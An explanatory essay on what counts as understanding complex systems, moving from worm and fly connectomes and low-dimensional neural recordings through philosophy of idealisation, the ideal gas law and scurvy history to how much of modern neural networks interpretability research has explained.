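### Wiring maps of worm and fly brains

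For decades, biologists have had a complete wiring diagram of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with only about 300 neurons. In *Neuroscience's Existential Crisis* (Nautilus, 2021), the neuroscientist Grigori Guitchounts notes that researchers are still working out how the worm's connections produce its behaviour, and arguably don't fully understand the animal.

A wiring diagram was enough to simulate the 6502 because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. Jonas and Kording point out that for neurons, researchers would also need to know, for example, which chemical each one releases and how strongly each connection responds. The worm data therefore aren't quite complete, since the map shows which neurons are connected but not how each neuron responds to its inputs.

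In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simulation, with the same simple model for every neuron and a prediction of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation, it correctly predicted neurons that respond to taste and that a fly needs to start feeding. The model leaves out most of a neuron's biology but still provides a useful understanding of one behaviour.

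Maps of larger brains contain far more data. A map of a mouse brain would take up two exabytes, about 20,000 times as much as all the books ever written. Jeff Lichtman, who maps brains at Harvard, told Guitchounts that he did not expect a complete map to lead to a full understanding of the brain. He compared a brain to New York City, where so much happens at once that nobody can suddenly say they understand it. He thought neuroscientists should describe the brain first and let hypotheses come from the description.

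Guitchounts was not fully persuaded, because every description leaves something out, and deciding what to leave out already takes some understanding. His recordings from rat brains came to 13 trillion numbers, but his paper about them was under two dozen pages and left out whatever wasn't relevant to his questions.

### Many neurons, few dimensions

Researchers can decide what to leave out by looking for patterns that many neurons share. If the activity of 100 neurons always rises and falls together, a single number can describe it at any moment, so the activity has one dimension. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) review experiments on insects and mammals that recorded up to hundreds of neurons at once. In nearly all of these experiments, far fewer dimensions than neurons captured most of the variation in activity.

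Gao and Ganguli suggest that the activity may have few dimensions because the task is simple, rather than because the brain is simpler than it looks. Suppose a monkey reaches for a target again and again. Two numbers, the direction of the reach and the time since it began, specify where the monkey is in the task. If the average activity of its neurons changes smoothly with direction and time, only a limited number of patterns can appear during the experiment, however many neurons the monkey has. They call this limit the neuronal task complexity, and prove that the activity can't have more dimensions than that. Recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions supported their explanation. Recording more neurons during the same task wouldn't add dimensions.

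Their theory also implies that the number of neurons researchers have to record grows with the logarithm of the task's complexity, so squaring the complexity only doubles the number. This is encouraging because the number of neurons that researchers could record at once was doubling only about every 7.4 years. At that rate, they would need more than a century to be able to record every neuron in a typical mammalian circuit. The result assumes that activity is spread across the neurons at random, so that a small sample reflects the whole. It could fail if a few unusual neurons did something important.

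Gao and Ganguli found these simplified pictures of brain activity remarkably informative, while Jonas and Kording learned little from the six signals in the 6502. The chip was also doing a simple task, only starting up games, so most of what it can do never appeared in the data. And a short summary of activity doesn't necessarily reveal the mechanism that produces it. For example, an engineer could detect the chip's clock perfectly without knowing how the chip adds.

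Gao and Ganguli borrow a test of understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman. By this test, people understand a theory if they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. An irreducible automaton may therefore be impossible to understand cell by cell but easy to understand at a coarser level. Gao and Ganguli hope for a series of brain models with different amounts of detail, which would show which details matter for a given behaviour.

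### How neural networks learn

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) apply a similar test to the training of neural networks. The learning rule is compact and researchers can record every step, yet experts often can't predict even roughly what a change to the training will do. Stein and Raidl attribute this to three properties that networks share with complex systems in nature: sensitivity to the starting point, feedback, and sensitivity to outside conditions.

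A formula from population biology shows how much a small change in the starting point can matter. It replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), over and over. Starting from 0.51 gives about 0.53 after ten rounds, but starting from 0.52 gives about 0.996. Biologists can't count a wild population exactly, so forecasts made with this formula soon fail. Researchers who train a neural network know its starting weights exactly and can repeat the run, but they may still have to run it to find out what happens. In experiments by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, changing only the spread of the random starting weights altered the error rate on new examples by up to 12 percentage points. Kaiming He and colleagues found a network that learned with one spread but failed to learn with another.

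The program calculates each change to a weight from the network's current error, which can depend on all the other weights. This creates feedback, because each change affects the error and so the next change to every other weight. In a table of these effects like the one for Simon's building, the large numbers wouldn't have to fall into blocks.

For a network, the outside conditions are its training data. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang altered one training image so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. When the network was trained with the altered image, its answers changed on 16 of 30 test images.

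Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing its causes would fundamentally change how networks learn. Their examples show that researchers often fail to foresee the results of training, but that is only weak evidence that nobody ever could. They also suggest that coarse-graining may help. Ecologists, for example, can't write a formula for the fate of each fox and rabbit, but they can describe how the two populations rise and fall together.

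The studies of starting weights are a precedent within machine learning. Glorot and Bengio, and later He and colleagues, ignored the individual weights and calculated how the typical size of the signals changes from one layer to the next. Each team derived a short formula for how widely to spread the starting weights so that the signals stay at a workable size, and engineers still use both formulas. The formulas can't predict the final value of any weight, but they help engineers avoid many of the starting points from which a deep network would learn badly or not at all.

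## When an incomplete or partly false explanation counts as understanding

Coarse-graining leaves details out. Many scientific explanations also include assumptions that scientists know to be false. Economists treat buyers as perfectly rational, for example, and geneticists treat populations as infinitely large. Philosophers disagree about whether people can understand something through a false account. Any explanation of a brain or a large network that is short enough to follow will probably be incomplete and partly false, so its value depends partly on the answer to this question.

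### Whether understanding requires truth

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig thinks that people understand a subject when they grasp how pieces of information about it explain and support one another. He allows some of this information to be false, as long as the errors are not central. A historian who gets the date of one battle wrong can still understand a war, but one who is wrong about which countries fought in it can't. The main argument for requiring the central information to be true is that an explanation can be coherent and still be false. A conspiracy theory may link hundreds of events, and its believers may feel that everything makes sense, but they don't understand what happened.

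The philosopher Catherine Elgin replies that this standard would exclude some of the best science. Copernicus's central claim that the Earth moves around the sun in circles was false, yet he understood the planets better than astronomers who put the Earth in the middle. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, Elgin instead requires that a person's commitments as a whole be grounded in fact, respond to evidence and support non-trivial inferences. A conspiracy theory fails this test because its believers explain away contrary evidence. Someone on Kvanvig's side could answer that Copernicus's understanding came entirely from the true part of his theory, that the planets go around the sun.

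Michael Strevens holds that an explanation has to identify the factors that make a difference to what happens, but that a model may be false about everything else. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, gives the example of a model that treats gas molecules as perfect spheres. Real molecules have other shapes, but their shape doesn't affect how the pressure of a gas changes with its volume, so for Strevens the false assumption does no harm to the explanation.

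Elgin thinks that false assumptions can reveal common patterns as well as save effort. One of her examples, from the philosopher Angela Potochnik, is a model of water dripping from a tap. Just before a drop breaks off, physicists can treat the water as a line with no width and ignore gravity. This makes the equations simple enough to solve, and the solution shows why drops of different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point. An exact calculation for each liquid would include many details that differ from case to case, and Elgin argues that these would hide the common pattern.

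Potochnik says scientists use false models because nature is complex and human minds are limited. Elgin disagrees that our limits are a reason, and argues that even an omniscient God would do well to use such models to understand the patterns in fluids and populations. For example, geneticists treat a population as infinite to remove the effects of chance and see what other causes would do by themselves. A being that knew every birth and death would still have to set chance aside to isolate the effects of those causes.

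Strevens has a good reply. The false model helped physicists discover that gravity makes almost no difference near the breaking point and that these liquids all break in nearly the same shape. Once they know these truths, they can understand the drop without believing anything false. Similarly, Elgin's God could truthfully describe what would happen to a population if chance had no effect.

Henk de Regt, another philosopher of science, connects understanding with skill. He considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without calculating exactly, a test much like Feynman's. Newton's theory of gravity passes, although Einstein's is more accurate. One objection is that an astrologer can see at once what a horoscope implies. De Regt answers that an explanation must also fit the evidence, which astrology does not.

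Both sides reject conspiracy theories and accept the model of the drop. They disagree mainly about whether the model's false assumptions are part of what people understand or only a tool for reaching that understanding. Strevens's account is more helpful in practice because people can apply it by checking whether a false assumption makes a difference to the question they are asking.

### The range of the gas law

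Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, suggest that the main battleground of this dispute is the ideal gas law. The law gives the pressure P of a gas from its volume V, its temperature T and the amount of gas n, with a fixed constant R:

P = nRT / V

It explains why halving the volume doubles the pressure. The molecules have half as much space, so they hit each part of the walls twice as often. But the law treats molecules as points that take up no room and don't attract one another, and both assumptions are false. In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected for them:

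P = nRT / (V − nb) − an² / V²

The number b allows for the space the molecules take up, and a for their attraction, which weakens their impact on the walls. For carbon dioxide, b is about 0.043 litres per mole and a is about 3.64 in matching units. For one mole of the gas (44 grams) at 300 K (27 °C) in a one-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.9 bar. Allowing for the size of the molecules raises this to 26.1 bar, and allowing for their attraction lowers it to 22.4 bar. The ideal gas law's figure is therefore about 11% too high.

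| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | How far the ideal law is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar | 0.4% |
| 5 litres | 4.99 bar | 4.89 bar | 2% |
| 1 litre | 24.9 bar | 22.4 bar | 11% |
| 0.1 litres | 249 bar | 71 bar | 250% |

For this amount of gas at this temperature, the percentage error is roughly 10 divided by the volume in litres, except in very small containers. Someone who can accept an error of 1% can use the ideal gas law in any container of 10 litres or more. The law's false assumptions are harmless at 25 litres but misleading at 1 litre, and the law is useful because chemists know the range in which it works. The van der Waals equation is also only approximate, but it is accurate enough to show where the simpler law goes wrong.

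The ideal gas law fails in a different way at 0.1 litres, where some of the carbon dioxide turns to liquid and the real pressure is about 67 bar. Molecules that didn't attract one another would never form a liquid, so the law can't explain why the gas liquefies, however much error someone accepts.

Calling a model a good approximation doesn't tell its users which errors to expect. Elgin points out that one model may be slightly wrong in every case, while another is accurate apart from a few outliers. A third may be accurate only in the cases scientists care about, and a fourth may describe a whole population well but none of its members. Shoppers, for example, aren't perfectly rational, but their departures from rationality can cancel out across a market. A model of that market could predict total car sales without explaining why one customer bought a blue Toyota.

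### Scurvy and the limits of a working cure

Scurvy shows both the value of partial understanding and the danger of not knowing when it applies. The disease is caused by a lack of vitamin C and eventually kills. Some sailors knew that citrus fruit helped against it more than 300 years before anyone identified the vitamin. On an East India Company voyage in 1601, James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the crew of his own ship, who stayed much healthier than the crews of the other three.

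In 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, tested six treatments on twelve sailors with scurvy, giving each treatment to two men. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered best, and one of them was fit for duty within six days. Cider seemed to help a little. Vinegar, dilute sulphuric acid, seawater and a medicinal paste did not. In 1795 the Royal Navy agreed to supply its ships with lemon juice, and within a few years scurvy had almost disappeared from the fleet. Doctors were still wrong about its cause. Lind put much of the blame on damp air, which he thought blocked perspiration.

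Many doctors believed that the acid in the juice prevented scurvy. If so, limes would be as good as lemons, and Britain could get limes from its own colonies in the West Indies. In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. The lime juice contained much less vitamin C, and processing and storage destroyed most of what it had. At first hardly anyone noticed the difference, because steamships had shortened most voyages and crews could eat fresh food in port.

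Polar explorers, however, spent many months without fresh food. Scurvy broke out on the British Arctic Expedition of 1875–76 even though it carried lime juice, and the expedition came home early. An official inquiry blamed its commander for sending out sledging parties without the juice. Other experts lost faith in citrus and decided that scurvy came from poisons in badly preserved meat. The doctor on Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition held this theory, and scurvy broke out on that expedition too.

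The rule "lemon juice prevents scurvy" was useful understanding and probably saved thousands of lives. But the navy couldn't work out from it what could safely be changed. The acid theory seemed to fill that gap but led to the wrong answer, although Lind's experiment had already produced evidence against it, since neither vinegar nor sulphuric acid had cured anyone.

The navy could have avoided the mistake with much less than a complete understanding of scurvy. In 1907 the Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich found that guinea pigs develop scurvy when they eat only grain, which gave scientists a way to test any food. In 1918, 14 years before chemists identified vitamin C, Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London used such tests to show that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was nearly useless.

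### Why feeling that you understand is poor evidence

The doctors who believed in the acid theory presumably felt they understood the cure. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments, published in 2002 by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, on how well people judge their own understanding. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote step-by-step explanations in which each step caused the next. After that they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

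Participants rated their understanding of the devices lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities. Later studies found the same illusion in children and experts.

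People may confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, people who can easily use a zip might rate their understanding of it highly, and notice what they don't know only when they have to explain how the teeth lock together.

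Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, finds that most people's explanations are coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and suggests that scientists' explanations may not be so different. He thinks science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. De Regt also argues that a person can have the feeling of understanding without actually understanding, or the reverse.

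Even a correct calculation doesn't guarantee understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives an example from the 1690s, when Isaac Newton had to say which of three results with dice was the most likely: at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. Newton correctly calculated that it was the first, at about 67%, compared with 62% and 60% for the others. He also explained the result in words, saying that a player with six dice wins whenever a six comes up, but a player with twelve can throw a six and still lose.

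This explanation gives the wrong answer if the players need even numbers instead of sixes. By the same reasoning, the player with six dice would still have the better chance, but the chance of at least one even number in six throws is 98.4%, and the chance of at least two in twelve is 99.7%. The answer depends on how likely each die is to succeed, which Newton's explanation leaves out.

Shiffrin and colleagues conclude that scientists usually understand less than they think. Heck (2026) replies in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that all explanations are incomplete, so incompleteness by itself shouldn't count as an illusion. Heck would reserve the word "illusion" for cases such as when scientists ignore contrary evidence or don't realise how limited their explanation is. By this standard, a chemist who uses the ideal gas law at 25 litres is not under an illusion, but one who trusts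 it at 0.1 litres is.

### Four tests of partial understanding

These cases suggest four ways to check an explanation without relying on how convincing it feels:

1. It predicts cases that played no part in creating it.
2. People can use it to make changes that have the expected effect.
3. It does better than a simple rule that requires no understanding.
4. It comes with limits, so that its users know when to stop trusting it.

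Testing an explanation on new cases shows whether it only fits the old ones. Newton's explanation of the dice fails when the players need even numbers, and the acid theory fails when the acid comes from limes. Changing the system shows whether an explanation relies only on a correlation, such as the one between headaches and improving Parkinson's symptoms. Some sciences can't use this second test. Astronomers, for example, can't move a planet to see what happens.

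The simple rule in the third test is a baseline. In a town where it rains on 5% of days, a forecaster who is right 93% of the time does worse than someone who always predicts dry weather. Lind's comparison between treatments served a similar purpose. If he had given oranges and lemons to all twelve sailors, he couldn't have ruled out rest as the cause of their recovery.

The fourth test is the easiest to forget because an explanation can fail it and still work well for a long time. "Citrus prevents scurvy" seemed to hold for decades, and the short voyages of the steamship era hid its failure. The ideal gas law passes all four tests, and it does especially well on the fourth because there is a formula for its error. An explanation can pass the tests without being complete or free of false assumptions. What Hayek called an "explanation of the principle" can pass if it predicts a general pattern,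 even when it can't predict the details of any one case.

However, passing the tests does not prove that an explanation has the right mechanism, because two explanations may make the same predictions for every case tried so far but differ on the next one.

### Judging explanations of neural networks

Researchers who study neural networks need tests like these because incompatible explanations can both look right. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two teams that studied how networks perform the same mathematical task and proposed plausible but incompatible mechanisms. The paper requires a mechanistic explanation to be about the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace an unbroken chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out to be false.

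They then list "explanatory virtues", qualities they think make an explanation more likely to be true. Some of these correspond to the tests above.

| Test | Closest criterion in Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts new cases | Fruitfulness, the probability that the explanation gives to data not available when someone wrote it | Almost none |
| Supports successful changes | The requirement for an unbroken chain of causes | The test asks only for the expected effect, so a single known cause may be enough |
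| Beats a simple baseline | Being hard to vary | The criterion compares an explanation only with slightly edited versions of itself |
| Comes with limits | Making predictions that could be false | An explanation can be testable without anyone having found its limits |

The idea that a good explanation is hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn it into a score:

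score = log(probability of the data, given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score. With complexity in bits and logarithms to base 2, a patch that adds 20 bits raises the score only if it makes the data more than 2²⁰ (about a million) times as probable. This discourages people from rescuing a bad theory with one exception after another. But an explanation could score better than all its close variants and still worse than a very different rule, so researchers also need a baseline.

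Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that cover many things at once or appeal to general laws, and they think current methods are weak on both. Researchers usually study circuits one at a time, where each circuit is a set of connected components that carries out a particular task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a network's features to naming every species of beetle without learning how beetles evolved. They see more promise in compact proofs, the method Gross and colleagues used on small transformers.

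Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are stricter about truth than Elgin. They count an explanation as mechanistic only if it refers to real things, rather than using idealisations to make something easier to grasp. They also distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one that goes through the same steps. For example, one program might calculate 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 from left to right, and another from right to left. Both get 24, but through different intermediate numbers. An account of the first program would predict every output of the second and still be wrong about how the second works.

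This stricter standard matters most to people who want to change the system. An account that gives the right outputs by the wrong steps could pass the first test but fail the second, because someone who altered one of its supposed steps wouldn't get the expected result. The match between steps can still be approximate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure its degree over a chosen set of inputs and accept that the right precision depends on the purpose. Guaranteeing that a critical system is safe may need a very precise explanation, while monitoring or steering a model might need much less precision.

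Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that mechanistic interpretability depends on an unproved assumption. A network might use "alien concepts", which affect its behaviour but which people can't understand even with help. The strong version of their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is that people can understand everything important about how such a system behaves, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. They offer no argument for either version. Partial understanding doesn't strictly require even the weak version, since an explanation of one behaviour can be useful when most of the others remain unexplained.

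### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that when scientists use a neural network to understand something else, such as a disease, the main obstacle is "link uncertainty" rather than the network's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to explain.

Sullivan begins with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin on a board stand for two groups of people. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and the board ends up segregated. This shows how mild preferences could segregate a city, but for years there was no evidence on whether they did. The model was completely transparent, but people couldn't use it to explain real segregation until researchers had studied why families move.

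Sullivan then compares three equally opaque neural networks. One classifies photographs of moles as healthy or cancerous. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so Sullivan thinks the network can add to their understanding, at least for the mostly white-skinned patients in its training data. A second, called deep patient, predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It predicted a common form of diabetes poorly, and its designers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes in routine check-ups. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions about whom to test rather than the causes of disease.

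The third network classified people as gay or straight from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell gay men from straight men 91% of the time, and gay women from straight women 83% of the time. Its designers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth, so its accuracy gave little support to the theory.

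These examples show that evidence about the world matters, but they don't show that opacity is unimportant. We know the rule that Schelling's coins follow, but nobody can state the rule that a trained network follows. Nobody can find it by trying every possible image either, because there are about 10²³⁶ black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 dots. Sullivan's argument also depends on some knowledge of what a network responds to. For instance, if a network distinguishes wolves from dogs, researchers have to check that it isn't relying on snow in the background. Sullivan suggests using maps that highlight the parts of an image that most influence the answer, but each map covers only one image and may be unreliable.

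Sullivan later gave opacity a larger role in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, which argues that when mistakes would do more harm, people need both stronger outside evidence and more transparency about how the model works. This position is better because a researcher who uses a network to suggest hypotheses can test them afterwards, but a patient may have surgery because of a single answer.

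Sullivan's original argument doesn't make networks themselves easier to understand, and Sullivan accepts that opacity can prevent people from learning how a model works. But an explanation of a network is also a model, and the network is the part of the world it describes. Like Schelling's board, a neat diagram of how a network adds two numbers shows one way it could happen, and researchers still need evidence that the network does it that way. They can get this evidence more easily than Schelling could, because they can change any part of the network and run it again.

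Some critics want to abandon opaque models in high-stakes decisions because any simplified explanation of them must be wrong somewhere. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that science has never required strict truth, and that the task is to tell useful idealisations from deceptive ones. Sullivan examined leading methods that score how much each input contributed to a decision, and explanations of what change would have reversed it, and found that both can fail as idealisations. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that an extra £3,000 of income would have changed the decision. This could be true of the model and still mislead the applicant, if the model was using income as a stand-in for something that a pay rise wouldn't change.

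## How much of a neural network has been explained

Researchers give very different figures for how much of a neural network they understand. In October 2026 one researcher estimated that about 90% of the neurons in a large language model have a clear main job. Another replied that people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because there are at least four ways to measure how much of a network someone has explained. The table applies each measure to a company with 1,000 employees and then to a network.

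| Measure | In the company | In the network | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts with a clear description | 900 employees have a one-line job description | The share of neurons that researchers can describe | How the parts work together |
| Accuracy of the descriptions | They predict what each employee does on a given day | How well descriptions predict activations | What each activation does to the output |
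| Performance after replacement | Temporary staff who follow only the descriptions keep the company running | How well the network works when an explained version replaces part of it | Rare cases that hardly affect the average |
| Behaviours traced | An outsider can follow 50 kinds of order from start to finish | The share of behaviours with a known circuit | Behaviours nobody has thought to look for |

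A network can score well on one measure and badly on another. For instance, an exact copy of a network passes the replacement test perfectly but explains nothing.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Researchers first tried to explain networks one neuron at a time. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, some neurons had a clear function, such as detecting curves. Others were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several things that seem unrelated. One neuron responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

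Two projects in 2023 suggested that language models were even harder to understand. At Anthropic, a person rated neurons from a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did. At OpenAI, Nick Cammarata started a project in which GPT-4 wrote descriptions of neurons in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. According to Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

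The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Suppose a network stores three properties of a text in two numbers. It can represent each property as a direction in a plane, with the three directions 120° apart. If only one property is present, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −½ along the other two, and replacing negative readings with zero removes the error. If two properties are present, the reading for each is ½ instead of 1. But if each property appears independently in 1% of texts, a given pair occurs together in only one text in 10,000, so storing the third property rarely causes errors.

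The trick works better with more numbers, because the supply of nearly perpendicular directions grows very quickly. It also makes single neurons almost meaningless. Many arrangements would work about equally well, so the properties that share a neuron need not have anything in common.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be independent and still not line up with neurons. For example, one feature might raise the activations of two neurons, while a second raises one and lowers the other. Both neurons then respond to both features, although there are no more features than neurons.

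### What sparse autoencoders leave out

If superposition is the problem, researchers have to separate the features before they can study them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this. It represents the activations from one place in the original network as a few active features from a large dictionary, then approximately reconstructs the activations from those features alone. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one that OpenAI trained for GPT-4, with a dictionary of 16 million features.

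The features are much easier to interpret than neurons were thought to be, but the rebuilt activations are not exact. To measure how much the errors matter, researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model and run the rest of it. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (July 2024), the interpretability researcher argued that the results were much worse than most people realised. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders usually reduced a language model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Tracing a circuit through several layers would require several autoencoders, which could make the model even worse.

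The usual way of reporting results hid this. Suppose a model has a log-loss of 2.0, which rises to 12.0 when researchers wipe out all the activations at one point, and to 2.5 when they insert the autoencoder there instead. The autoencoder avoids 9.5 of the 10 points of added loss, so a paper could report that it recovers 95% of the loss. But a model improves from 12.0 to 2.5 early in training, and the last half point may take most of the computing power. Bushnaq therefore preferred to ask how much computing power it would take to train a model with the same loss. Leo Gao of OpenAI broadly agreed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the point seemed true but that autoencoders could still be useful.

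OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 was at the top of Bushnaq's range. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) reports that GPT-4 with an autoencoder inserted performed like a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

Reconstruction error falls only slowly as autoencoders get larger. OpenAI fitted a curve to this error as training compute increased, measuring it as a percentage of the error from always guessing the average activation. If the curve continued to hold, an autoencoder trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still have an error of about 15%, and no amount of compute would bring it below 9%. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* finds that larger autoencoders mostly do poorly on the same pieces of text as smaller ones. A larger autoencoder may therefore reduce the average error without explaining the passages that a smaller one failed on.

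### Tracing circuits

A list of features doesn't show how a network gets from a question to an answer. Following the steps also requires knowing how a transformer is laid out. It divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and blocks of neurons called MLPs process the result.

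In March 2025 Anthropic published a circuit-tracing method that diagrams the steps behind a single answer. It replaces the model's neurons with learned features that imitate their output, then calculates how strongly each active feature influences the others. One diagram showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for "Texas" became active first and then led to "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as the diagram predicted.

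Anthropic's team said that the diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even where a diagram is available, it contains an "error" node that nobody can interpret wherever the learned features fail to reproduce the neurons' output, and the method does not explain why the attention heads look at particular earlier tokens. Because the researchers chose the prompts, the figure does not measure how much of the model's behaviour has been explained. Nobody can calculate the share of a chatbot's behaviours that have a known circuit without a list of everything it can do, and no such list exists.

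In November 2025, OpenAI described small transformers that it had made easier to trace by fixing most of their weights at zero during training, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. *Do we need sparsity afterall* notes that this produces smaller and less tangled circuits. In one model, a handful of components accounted for how it chose a single or double quotation mark to end a piece of text in Python code. These models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability. Their circuits were complete enough to check in detail, but they explained simple tasks in models built to be traced. A company that wants to understand its existing chatbot can't assume that it works the same way.

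Researchers have also returned to tracing circuits through ordinary neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do. They built a method that traces circuits through neurons from beginning to end, which avoids the errors that a second network such as an autoencoder would introduce.

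### The case against superposition

In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its original evidence, some of which he had helped produce. He and Chris Olah had found the circuit that first introduced superposition, in which InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. They had assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from that combination, but Cammarata now says none do. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

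Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report in the Chinese technology press, gives Cammarata's new reading of both famous examples. The "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, as many dogs and some cars do in photographs. The neuron for cats and cars detects a sharp V shape. Foxes' faces, flames and jets of water also activate it, while round shapes suppress it. Researchers misread the neurons partly because they studied them by generating images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible. The training photographs included so many animals that the generated images picked up whiskers and fur.

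InceptionV1's last layer was a more serious problem, since almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the network's design. He trained a network of the same size on the same data, but with newer design features, such as connections that carry information past a layer unchanged. In its last layer, 99% to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

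To see what happens when a network has too few neurons, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it. Each of the ten came to detect a broader but still coherent feature, rather than the mix of unrelated features that superposition would predict. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a different angle.

This is good evidence about that layer, but it may not settle the question for language models. Superposition is useful when features are rare, because rare features seldom interfere with one another. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, so even a network capable of superposition would be unlikely to mix them with unrelated features. Facts about minor politicians or obscure chemicals are a better test, because most texts don't mention them.

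In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linda Linsefors argues that superposition probably occurs in a transformer's residual stream, the list of numbers that connects the neurons, where the need for compression is much greater. She doesn't expect it in the neurons themselves, partly because overlapping features everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. If she is right, researchers could read individual neurons but would still need a way to separate the features in the residual stream.

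### What the 90% figure counts

Cammarata's estimate for language models comes from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. He counts each neuron's positive and negative "poles" separately because positive and negative activations can have different effects in such a model. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

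These figures depend on what counts as one job rather than two. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the count changes with the cutoff below which researchers ignore an activation. Tools can also report jobs that a neuron doesn't have. One tool showed some unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it looked only at earlier words and missed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata says that a single score is only a rough guide. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

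Many of the neurons counted as having one job also have what Cammarata calls offshoots. He thinks a neuron grows during training by extending to things related to what it already detects. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Calling this one job makes sense only if the neuron really developed that way. Leiphone describes another neuron that spread from yellow rapeseed flowers to other yellow things, then round things, dogs in fields, and finally broccoli. With that many steps, someone could connect almost any two things after the fact, so the explanation is easy to vary in Deutsch's sense. The best evidence for the explanation is that Cammarata has watched neurons grow this way during training. A stronger test would be to predict a neuron's next offshoot before it appears.

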